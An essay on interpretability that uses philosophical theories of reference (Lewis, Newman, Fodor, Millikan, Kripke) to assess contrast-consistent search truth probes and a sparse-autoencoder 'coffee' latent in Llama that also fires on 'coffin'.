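A theory that is only nearly true can still define its terms. Suppose the story is wrong about when Y went to the attic, and the real time was 11:37. No trio fits the story as told, but one trio fits the corrected story, and Lewis took the names to refer to its members. In general, the terms refer to the theory's nearest realization, provided it is near enough and no other is equally near. For everyday psychology, he proposed collecting the platitudes about pain, belief and other mental states, and requiring only that most of them hold. With three platitudes A, B and C, the theory becomes "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)".

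Theories about language models need this tolerance. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" So a theory on which the model accepts exactly one of each pair, a statement and its negation, is at best nearly true of its answers.

### From relations to a loss

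*Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, written by Kaarel Hänni for a team that included June Ku, turns Lewis's idea into a way of searching networks. A researcher chooses some concepts, writes down the relations they satisfy, and expresses these as a loss, a number that grows as a candidate feature violates the relations. The researcher then looks for the features with the lowest loss. A feature with a low but nonzero loss is like a near-realization. The search needs no labels, which matters for concepts such as utility. Nobody can label outcomes with the utilities a network assigns them, but if such utilities exist, we know some of the relations they should satisfy.

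Hänni's main example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS turns each yes-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A probe gives each statement a reading r(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reading should be the probability that the statement is true.

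A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Squaring the violation gives

consistency loss = [r(x⁺) − (1 − r(x⁻))]².

A probe could bring this to zero by giving every statement 0.5. Burns and colleagues therefore also required the readings to be confident. One of the two statements is false, so the lower reading should be close to 0:

confidence loss = min{r(x⁺), r(x⁻)}².

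The confidence loss alone would be zero for a probe that rates everything false. CCS adds the two losses, averages over all pairs, and adjusts w and b to make the result small. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 have a consistency loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Two readings of 0.5 total 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages r(x⁺) and 1 − r(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

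We can try the loss on the four sentences about Paris. In each row below, we treat a property as a probe that outputs 1 if a sentence has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

| Property | "Paris is in France" and its negation | "Paris is in Spain" and its negation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| City and country belong together | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Contains the word "not" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

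Belonging fails the test because negating a sentence doesn't change which city and country it mentions. But "contains the word *not*" passes perfectly. CCS removes this property by normalising the activations before training. It subtracts the average activation of all the x⁺ statements from each of them, and does the same separately for the x⁻ statements. The "not" property is 0 for every affirmative sentence and 1 for every negated one, so after the subtraction it is 0 everywhere. Truth becomes +½ for true sentences and −½ for false ones in both groups, so a probe can still read it. As Hänni notes, the purpose of this step is to remove another solution that satisfies both assumptions about truth. The step doesn't follow from either assumption.

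Falsehood is also a solution, since its readings (0, 1 and 1, 0) have zero loss. CCS therefore can't determine which of its two answers means "yes", and Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under whichever labelling scored higher. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle distinguish the two answers, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but one false part is enough to make it false.

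Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So on these datasets CCS found a feature that correlates with truth and doesn't just repeat the model's output. Burns and colleagues inferred that this feature represented truth because they assumed that few other features would satisfy the constraints.

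### Arbitrary features satisfy the constraints

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that assumption false in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any property g that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Let r(x⁺) = g and r(x⁻) = 1 − g. The consistency loss is [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{g, 1 − g}² = 0, because either g or 1 − g is always 0.

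For example, suppose the questions are "Is Paris in France?", "Is Paris in Spain?", "Is Rome in Italy?" and "Is Rome in Spain?", and let g be 1 for questions about Rome and 0 for questions about Paris. The resulting probe accepts "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in Spain" and rejects their negations. It rejects "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" and accepts their negations. It answers half the questions correctly, and its loss is zero. Normalisation doesn't rule out this probe, because g varies among the affirmative sentences.

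Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for probes that satisfy the constraints imperfectly. Any probe can be altered by replacing both readings r with 1 − r on every question where its answer differs from g. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards readings near 0 but not near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues instead square the smallest of r(x⁺), r(x⁻), 1 − r(x⁺) and 1 − r(x⁻), which is 0.1 before and after the swap. The altered probe then has exactly the same loss as the original but answers every question according to g. By Lewis's standard, the theory behind CCS has a vast number of equally near realizations, so a term defined by it refers to nothing.

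These theorems don't show that training would ever find such probes, or that a linear probe could express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had CCS classify film reviews as positive or negative using activations from Chinchilla-70B. When they randomly ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed", accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many of the trained probes perfectly separated the prompts by their last word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then reproduced those wrong answers, though they did well on other topics.

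The effect depends on the model and the method. In a model tuned to follow instructions, it appeared only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Simpler methods such as principal component analysis mostly gave correct answers about companies. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that a probe that seems to detect Alice's opinion may only detect whether two words in the prompt match. But probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right information and the constraints failed to select it.

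Utility has the same problem. Under the standard axioms, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Hänni points out that the expectation of any random variable has this property. For example, an even lottery between four cups of coffee and none has an expected two cups, and ranking lotteries by expected cups satisfies all the axioms. A feature that tracks expected coffee would therefore qualify as the network's utility function, whatever the network prefers. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its preferences more prominent. This would help the search, but the axioms would still allow the coffee feature.

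### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem decades before Lewis wrote. His *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) was a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell's view, as Landini (2018) puts it in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, was that "all of our empirical knowledge in physics concerns structure alone". Newman objected that such knowledge would be almost empty. Suppose a theory claims only that some relation arranges three things in a line. A spoon, the Moon and Mount Everest satisfy it, because we can define a relation that holds from the spoon to the Moon, from the Moon to Everest, and between nothing else. We can do this for any structure and any collection with enough members, so we learn from the theory only how many things there are.

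The Rome probe exploits the same freedom. We choose an answer to each question as we like, then define the reading of each negation so that the constraints hold. (A similar problem affects alignment maps, which can match nearly any network to any algorithm if nothing restricts them.)

John Winnie gave a related proof that no scientific theory has a unique realization. Lewis replied that the proof works only if we may reinterpret old terms, such as "is bigger than", along with the new ones. The detective's story can single out three people because "attic", "bomb" and "billiard room" keep their ordinary meanings. Lewis's reply does little to help CCS, because the only old terms in CCS are negation and the arithmetic of probability. Neither has anything to do with where Paris is, so the constraints don't distinguish right answers about Paris from wrong ones.

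### Adding relations

Hänni proposes a richer theory, in which a truth feature must be consistent with "and", "or" and the rules of inference, or with the laws of probability. This would exclude some rivals, such as a feature that tracks whether a prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed". If the endings are random, the ending for "A and B" need not follow from the endings for A and for B. But logic alone can't single out truth. Ten independent statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination extends to all their compounds without contradiction. Adding facts such as "no city is in two countries" excludes more candidates, but a reading that swaps France and Spain throughout still satisfies that fact.

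Some coherent rivals probably exist inside language models as representations of other people's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, since this helps predict what they write. Such beliefs would also satisfy consistency conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within clusters to remove distracting features, but this gave no benefit in a test where the prompt itself affected the knowledge feature. With Mistral-7B, the accuracy of CCS was 0.65 under the default prompt and 0.74 and 0.76 under two others. Cluster normalisation also could not separate general from simulated knowledge.

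Labels may make it easier to tell two concepts apart. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe. That is decent evidence that the two probes track different properties, but the truth probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth, as the paper acknowledges.

Lewis recognised that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements carried over well to statements joined by "and" in Llama-3.1-8B, but less well to statements joined by "or". A search that required directions to handle "or" perfectly might therefore reject the best truth direction the model has.

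Testing small groups of statements isn't enough either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives exact conditions under which a model's probabilities for a pair of statements are coherent, but notes that meeting them for every pair doesn't establish that all the model's probabilities are jointly coherent. For example, suppose a model gives A, B and C a probability of ½ each and assigns probability 1 to any two of them having opposite truth values. Each pair is coherent, but the three together are not, because there are only two truth values and at least two of the statements must share one.

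Labelled examples constrain the theory differently, by connecting it to the world. Hänni compares this to combining a coherence theory of truth, on which statements are true if they fit together, with a correspondence theory, on which they are true if they match the facts. Labelling just "Paris is in France" as true would rule out both falsehood and the Rome probe. However, labels bring back the correlates that affect ordinary probes. People also can't label statements when they don't know whether they are true, which was much of the reason for searching without labels.

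### Natural properties and learned features

In later work, Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others. Mass and charge mark real similarities between things, whereas "is either a spoon or the Moon" does not. He held that when several candidates fit a theory, its terms refer to the most natural ones. This rule would exclude the Rome probe, which needs an odd mixture of city and negation. It is much less clear that it would exclude Alice's opinion or the probability that someone would assert a sentence, since both seem natural.

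In Hänni's version, the natural properties are the features the network has learned, and we search only among those. This is a strong restriction, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-no questions and a dictionary of tens of thousands of features will contain almost none of them. It rules out Newman's construction, since we can't create a learned feature just by defining it.

But CCS searches all directions at a layer rather than a list of learned features, and most of these directions may not be features. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, which give 1,200 statements. A direction that produces a chosen set of answers has to satisfy 1,200 linear equations. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, some direction will generally satisfy them for any set of answers with as many "yes" as "no". Testing on held-out questions would expose a direction that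 fits arbitrary answers, because it would fail on those questions. The test wouldn't expose a direction for Alice's opinion, which carries over to new questions as long as Alice keeps giving her opinion.

Nobody yet knows how to list a network's features, as Hänni admits. Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect substitute because they split and absorb concepts. Even a complete list would probably include both truth and Alice's opinion, and we would still need a way to choose between them.

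In current methods, this is mostly salience, meaning how prominent a feature is in the activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches directly for a consistent set of labels. When two labels contradict each other, its algorithm tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best-scoring one. The algorithm does no better than chance when the concept isn't salient to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on political statements, with prompts that asked whether each statement was factually correct. All but one of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The exception combined many probes based on principal component analysis.

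Work on CCS has clarified the method without making its answer unique. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that one of the two loss terms is necessary, but not for the reason Burns and colleagues gave. It argues for a relative definition of consistency, which turns the search into a linear problem. It also replicates the finding that truth and polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) share a subspace. The constraint still concerns only statements and their negations. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) interprets a CCS reading as the model's internal estimate of truth, but given the proofs by Farquhar and colleagues, the loss alone can't justify that interpretation.

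### Choosing a psychological description

Ku faces the uniqueness problem for brains. People could map many psychological descriptions onto the same brain, and Ku wants to identify the one that the brain implements. A candidate is a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences instead of bare causal states. Ku combines David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes the beliefs and desires that make sense of a system's behaviour. The best candidate should do well on four criteria:

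- Isomorphism: the steps of the algorithm match the causal steps in the brain, for all possible inputs and not only the actual ones.
- Coherence: the credences and preferences fit together. Credences in a statement and its negation, for instance, should add up to 1.
- Instrumental rationality: the actions serve the preferences, given the credences.
- Parsimony: the description is as simple as possible.

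Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever clouds gather. We could say that she wants to stay dry and acts on that desire, or that she wants to get wet and always does what she expects will keep her dry. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and are about equally simple, but she is instrumentally rational only under the first.

The same criterion helps with utility. Ranking lotteries by expected coffee satisfies the axioms, but a preference for coffee poorly explains someone's actions if those actions don't tend to get her more coffee. Inputs and actions are old terms here, with fixed meanings, much as they were for Lewis, who defined mental states by their causal relations to stimuli, responses and one another. CCS has no such constraint, because its loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the feature.

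Ku's theory is a specification, not a method anyone can run on a brain, because it assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. We do have a complete causal model of an artificial network, though we can't test every possible input. It is also unclear how to weigh the criteria against each other when, say, a simpler description describes a person as less rational. Ku's formal theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. No program can compute this in general, so Ku would replace it with an approximation. Kolmogorov complexity also depends somewhat on the programming language, so the choice of language could decide between two nearly tied descriptions.

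## Deciding what a feature refers to

Ku's criteria help choose a description of a whole system, but researchers usually make claims about one feature at a time. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, report a feature whose reference is hard to decide. They studied Llama 3.1 8B using published sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. Another language model, o4-mini, had labelled the latents, and its label for one in layer 29 was "references to coffee". In a short passage about coffee shops and burials, this latent activated on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin".

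Both words contain the token "coff", whereas "coffee" on its own is a single, different token. On a passage about a barista that mentioned espresso, cappuccinos and coffee, the latent stayed inactive. (Elsewhere Ronge and colleagues describe it as active on "coffee" and related terms too, which doesn't fit this result.)

They also steered the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to its activations. After the words "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model wrote about margaritas. With multiples of 10, 20 and 30 it wrote about coffee, and at 50 it repeated "Coffe". They also gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral that broke off after "lowered the". The unsteered model continued with "coffin into the grave". With a multiple of −20, it continued with "casket into the ground", which still describes a burial but avoids the word "coffin".

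Other latents in the same model fit their labels better. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. But a latent labelled as about Morocco was also active on "morals" and "morsels". Strengthening it changed "Algeria" to "Morocco" in the output for one prompt, and made the output for another keep mentioning the morning. These are selected examples, mostly with one output per prompt, so they show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

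### The disjunction problem

We could say that the layer-29 latent means "coffee" and misfires on "coffin". We could also say that it means "coffee or coffin", or "contains the token *coff*", in which case firing on "coffin" is not an error. The choice matters in practice because someone monitoring a model for talk of coffee might try to repair a coffee detector that misfires, but would have little reason to keep a detector for the token *coff*.

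In 1987, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised what he called the disjunction problem for theories of the mind. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. In poor light, a horse may cause the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state means whatever causes it, then it means the disjunction "dog or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake.

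Let A be the set of inputs that activate a feature, and M the set of inputs that its content applies to. The feature is in error when it is active on an input outside M. If we define M as A, the feature can never be in error. Any theory that allows error therefore needs something other than the full set of activating inputs to determine M.

Fodor also pointed out that every cause belongs to a chain. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to a brain state. It is then unclear why the state should be about the dog rather than the image. For a language model, the chain runs from a cup of coffee to a person who writes about it, then to the text, its tokens and finally an activation. The layer-29 latent raises both difficulties, because "coff" is both a link in the chain and what coffee shops and coffins have in common.

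### Reliable correlation

The simplest theory is that a feature means whatever it correlates with reliably enough. A unit in an image network would mean "whiskers", for example, if it were nearly always active when whiskers were in the picture and rarely otherwise. Fred Dretske gave a strict version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F, given the signal and background conditions, is 1.

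Under the strict version, a latent that is sometimes active on "coffin" doesn't carry the information that coffee has come up. A looser threshold allows for error but makes the content depend on where we set it. Suppose that out of 100 activations, 80 are on coffee-related words, 15 on "coffin" and 5 on "coffers". The latent means coffee if we require 75% reliability but not if we require 90%. Its meaning would also change if we tested it on obituaries. The token "coff" is present every time and so passes at any threshold, which makes it what the latent most naturally refers to under this theory.

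The theory that a feature refers to whatever it correlates with best is the easiest to apply, because it requires only choosing a sample of texts and measuring the feature's values on them. Its main weakness is that a feature tends to correlate best with its nearest causes, which in a language model are the tokens. If that holds for every feature, the theory implies that a language model's features refer only to tokens.

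A defender can reply that some features respond to the same topic across many different tokens. The layer-18 latent is active on coffee words in three languages, and no single token predicts its activity as well as the topic does. Someone could say instead that the latent responds to any token on a list of those words, but the list would probably not predict its activity in a fourth language.

The problem of error is harder to answer. Dretske proposed that what a state correlates with during a learning period fixes its content, so later exceptions count as errors. Fodor objected that a horse seen in poor light during learning would also have caused the "dog" state. The objection applies more directly to language models, because a large training set almost certainly contains actual exceptions, such as coffins.

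### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution still bases meaning on causes, but ranks them. On his theory, a state means dog if dogs cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the state, horses seen in poor light would stop causing it too, but dogs would still cause it if the person learned to recognize horses in poor light. The horses' effect depends on the dogs' effect and not the other way round, so the state is an error when a horse causes it.

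The layer-29 latent doesn't fit this pattern. There is no sign that "coffin" activates it because coffee does. Both seem to activate it through the token "coff", and if that token stopped activating the latent, "coffeeshop" and "coffin" would presumably stop too. So the theory also supports the view that the latent refers to the token.

Checking this properly requires knowing how the latent would behave in an altered network. A researcher could retrain the model until "coffeeshop" no longer activated the latent, then test "coffin". But the result could depend on how the model was retrained. Changing how it processes the token would probably affect both words, while changing how it uses the surrounding text might affect only one. The theory concerns what would happen if we broke one connection and kept everything else as similar as possible, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure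 that similarity for networks.

Critics object that this account also makes the state mean the nearest link in the causal chain. Dogs cause the state only by looking a certain way, so dogs would have no effect if that look had none, and the state should therefore mean the look. Fodor answered that the effect doesn't depend on any single look. We recognise dogs from the front, from behind and by their bark, and if one of these routes failed, dogs would still cause the state by the others. This is a good defence of reading the layer-18 latent as coffee, but it doesn't help with the layer-29 latent, which apparently has only one route.

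### Functions from selection or training

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because the pumping, not the noise, helped animals with hearts survive. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, apply this idea of function to content. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the rest of the system respond to. A state can fail at its function, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump, so it can represent something incorrectly.

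Functions can also distinguish between properties that always occur together, such as having a heart and having a kidney, when only one of them explains success. If an animal needs to locate moving blood, a state that helps it do so is about hearts rather than kidneys.

Training might supply functions for a language model, though biological evolution can't. Harding summarises Nicholas Shea's theory of representation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The theory starts from a task function, which is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. In this theory, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about that property and the information helps explain how the system performs the task.

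Llama was trained mainly to predict the next token. After "coff", registering that the word may continue as "in" or "ers" helps with prediction, whether or not anyone is discussing coffee. The layer-29 latent therefore most likely refers to the token, though this conclusion depends on a guess about what the latent's direction contributed during training. A researcher could test the guess by removing the direction from copies of the model saved at several stages of training and measuring which predictions got worse.

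It is also unclear whether the function belongs to the latent or to a direction in the language model's activations. The latent is part of the autoencoder, which learned to reconstruct activations, and the language model never used the autoencoder in training. A function theorist who wants to know what the model represents should therefore ask about the function of the direction. If the autoencoder has merged several such directions into one latent, the latent may have no single function in the model.

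The best-known objection to historical theories of meaning is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate talks and acts like the original, but it has no history of selection or learning, so on a strict historical theory its states mean nothing. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce a file with exactly Llama's weights. The theory would then imply that Llama's file contains a representation of coffee but the identical random file doesn't, which is odd.

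Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. Landau and Keren explain that, in his view, the states can acquire content once Swampman interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. I find this reply reasonable for a creature that goes on learning, but less convincing for a copied network whose weights never change. People might keep using the copy because it works, which could count as a kind of selection. Harding notes that less successful models do quickly fall out of use.

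Even when we know a network's history, it can still be hard to decide what a feature refers to. Language models are pre-trained, then often trained further with other objectives, and they can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Harding points out that it is unclear whether learning from the prompt counts as stabilising a function. A feature could have one content relative to predicting text and another relative to answering questions correctly.

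### Causal history

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to. Later speakers learn the name from earlier ones and intend to use it the same way, so they can refer to a person they know almost nothing about. Kripke extended the idea to words for natural kinds, such as "gold".

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this approach to AI. Their main example is SmartCredit, a fictional network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so she is denied a mortgage. She asks why the number is about her creditworthiness. Nothing in the network's 10 layers and roughly 150,000 connections seems to explain this. But SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With other training data, the same program could have learned to predict political affiliation or favourite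 films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of this causal history.

The history also lets us identify a kind of error that we would miss by looking only at correlation. Suppose the assessors consistently underrated people who changed jobs often, and SmartCredit learned to do the same. Its scores would then correlate better with the assessors' opinions than with creditworthiness. But the assessors' scores were about creditworthiness even when they were wrong. If SmartCredit's scores inherit that content, they underrate the creditworthiness of the same people.

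This theory doesn't clearly settle what the coffee latent refers to. Nobody assigned that latent to coffee before or during training, and o4-mini's label came afterwards and had no effect on the model. The *word* "coffee" in the model's output is a better candidate for inherited reference, because the model learned it from people who used it to refer to coffee. To extend this to a latent, we would need a rule for which parts of the training history determine what an internal state refers to. Applying the theory requires tracing where the training data and labels came from, not just inspecting the weights.

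The standard objection to a causal theory of reference is that a causal history contains too many possible referents. SmartCredit's scores trace back to applicants' finances, to the forms they filled in and to the assessors' opinions of them. Defenders usually reply by adding a description or purpose to the theory. The assessors were trying to judge whether people would repay, so we can say that the scores refer to creditworthiness. This makes the theory more plausible but less purely causal, and it is not obvious what could replace the assessors' purpose when a feature emerges without labels.

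### Descriptions and intensions

Another approach starts from how the system itself would decide what falls under a concept. If someone thinks of coffee as the drink that people brew from a certain plant's roasted beans, the concept refers to whatever fits that description. More generally, the concept has an intension, and we can find part of it by asking what the person would count as coffee depending on how the world turned out.

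Ku argues that whether a system's concepts refer to external things depends on how the system reasons. One system might treat the fact that people call a drink "coffee" as proof that it is coffee, while another treats it as evidence that could mislead. If the second system learns that a café has been selling roasted chicory as "coffee", it concludes that the café's customers were wrong. This is a reason to interpret its concept as being about the drink and not the label.

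Here we need to know how the network responds to hypothetical cases and which features help produce those responses. A researcher could write the chicory story, ask the model whether the customers drank coffee, and check whether a candidate latent influences the answer. I expect the layer-29 latent to do badly on this test, because it responds to how a word is spelled. There is no evidence so far that it influences the model's conclusions about caffeine or roasting.

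Kripke's main argument against description theories was that people often have the wrong description, or one too vague to pick anything out. Someone who knows only that Einstein was a famous physicist still refers to Einstein. Defenders reply that the description may include facts about other people's usage, such as "the person my teachers called Einstein". They also hold that a person needn't be able to state an intension, which may show only in how they judge particular cases.

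Hilary Putnam (1975) raised a related problem by imagining a distant planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth would use the word "water" for different liquids, so what is in their heads doesn't fix what the word refers to. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests several ways to handle this problem when interpreting AI systems. Interpreters can include facts about the environment, or they can use only narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. He thinks that in practice a description such as "the clear liquid around here" can usually replace "water" without much loss.

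### The best overall interpretation

The theories so far assign content to features one at a time. Davidson and Lewis instead proposed interpreting a whole person at once. In Lewis's version (1974), we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the best sense of him overall. Lewis's version is closer to interpretability research than Davidson's because it lets the interpreter use facts about Karl's insides as well as his behaviour, while Davidson allowed only behaviour.

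On this approach, we compare whole packages of content. If the layer-29 latent means coffee, Llama represents coffee whenever it processes text about a coffin, yet nothing in its outputs about funerals suggests that it does. If the latent means the token, we don't have to attribute this strange and harmless mistake to the model. The second package is simpler and more charitable, so it is probably better.

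To apply the theory fully, we would need to know nearly everything about the network's computation and behaviour. Chalmers notes that this is more realistic for AI systems than for Karl, because we can inspect all of a network's weights and activations and run it on any input. The usual objection is that several interpretations may fit equally well, as with the umbrella carrier who might want to get wet. We can break many of these ties by using internal facts and preferring simple, rational interpretations. If some remain, an interpretationist can accept that there is no further fact about which interpretation is right.

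Chalmers uses "psychosemantics" for theories of what gives mental states their content. He groups most of the rules in these theories into information principles, which concern what causes a state, and use principles, which concern what the state causes. He reports a widespread view that neither kind is enough alone. Information principles work well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use principles handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate.

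The coffee latent shows why it is risky to judge a feature only by the information it carries or only by how the model uses it. Judged by its information, the latent looks like a token detector. Someone who saw only its use on the prompt about favourite drinks would conclude that it stands for coffee, since amplifying it makes the model talk about coffee. But perhaps amplifying it favours any word that begins with "coff", and "coffee" is the obvious one when the topic is drinks. Amplifying the latent on the funeral prompt would help to decide. If the model then writes "coffin", that would support the token reading, while "coffee" would support the original label.

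Even a correct account of what features refer to would leave out much of what people want to know. Chalmers argues for propositional interpretability, which describes a system in terms of its attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards whole propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal or only a supposition. His long-term aim is to log all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He thinks sparse autoencoders might log active concepts, but he rules out a separate latent for every proposition. He also doubts that every well-labelled latent stands for a concept. A latent labelled "sycophancy" may be active when a model flatters someone, but a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery.

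### Conditions that researchers can test

None of these theories comes with a procedure for a laboratory. Harding takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and translates each into an experiment on a network performing a task:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

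For information, the experiment is to train a probe and measure its loss on held-out inputs. Let Z be the property, h the activation, H(Z) our uncertainty about Z before seeing h, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

A probe's expected cross-entropy loss L measures how badly its predicted probabilities fit the true labels. It can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the label Z that remains once the activations h are known, so the activations carry at least H(Z) − L bits of information about Z. If half the texts mention coffee, H(Z) is 1 bit, and if a probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a text mentions coffee.

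To test whether a model uses the information about Z in an activation, a researcher makes the activation less informative about Z and checks whether performance on the task gets worse. The intervention has to cover every plausible way later layers might read Z, while leaving information about other properties roughly as it was. Actual interventions only approximate this. The output also has to get worse in the way we would expect from losing Z. Suppose a model is about to continue "the man with the children", and we remove information about whether the subject is singular. If the model gave "is" 99% and "are" 1% before, and gives each 50% afterwards, that supports the claim that it uses this information. If it instead gives 99% to "was", it is still predicting a singular verb, so the intervention has changed something other than number.

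Suppressing the layer-18 coffee latent has roughly the right effect. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about part of a Swedish breakfast that is grown mainly in Brazil. The unsteered model continued with "100% Arabica coffee". When they suppressed the latent, it wrote "100% natural", followed by text about vitamins. They didn't check what else the change affected, so Harding's condition on other properties is untested here.

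To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards the correct value and checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this happens because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the activation so that probes identify the word as a noun, while leaving the rest alone, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. The same test could distinguish a coffee detector that misfires from a token detector. If the layer-29 latent wrongly represents coffee when the input is about coffins, then correcting it should improve what the model writes about them, and merely replacing "coffin" with "casket" would not count as an improvement.

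Harding doesn't offer the three conditions as a complete theory and says they do little to settle exactly which content a representation has. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents. Chalmers regards the possibility of misrepresentation as a requirement that a good theory of content should meet, not as something that helps determine content.

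Freiesleben (2026) defines a part of a model as representing a concept if the part is both active when the input contains instances of the concept and such that manipulating it changes the concept's functional role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving common addition problems. Ronge and colleagues adopt this definition as a working hypothesis.

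Taken literally, the first condition is as weak as detection as Zhang and colleagues define it, because a latent that is always active would satisfy both. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labelled as being about climate change that was active on 96.67% of all tokens, and only the second condition could exclude it. The layer-29 coffee latent, by contrast, fails the first condition because it does not activate on espresso, cappuccino or even "coffee" in the barista passage. Strengthening it does bring coffee into the output, but this at best partly meets the second condition.

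### Where the choice of theory matters

We can reject the coffee label for this latent without deciding which theory is right. Most of the theories favour the token, the causal theory doesn't clearly support coffee, and the testable conditions also count against coffee. The theories also largely agree about features like the layer-18 latent, which follows its topic across languages and has the expected effect on the output. If a feature's causes, effects and training history all suggest the same content, a researcher can reasonably report that content without choosing a theory.

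The theories conflict when a feature tracks something closely related to the concept and there are reasons to call the exceptions errors. Suppose a direction has high values on true statements but also on widely repeated falsehoods, such as "People use only ten per cent of their brains". The direction might mean "true", in which case its high value on the claim about brains is an error, or it might mean "widely asserted", in which case that value is correct.

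| Theory | Likely content of the direction |
|---|---|
| Reliable correlation | "Widely asserted", because this fits every case |
| Asymmetric dependence | "True" if popular falsehoods raise it only because true statements do |
| Function | "Widely asserted" if it helped to predict what people write; "true" if later training rewarded correct answers that relied on it |
| Causal history | "True" if labels from people who were judging truth shaped it |
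| Description | "True" if the network's reasoning treats popularity as mere evidence |
| Best interpretation | Whichever makes better sense of the network's reasoning and outputs together |

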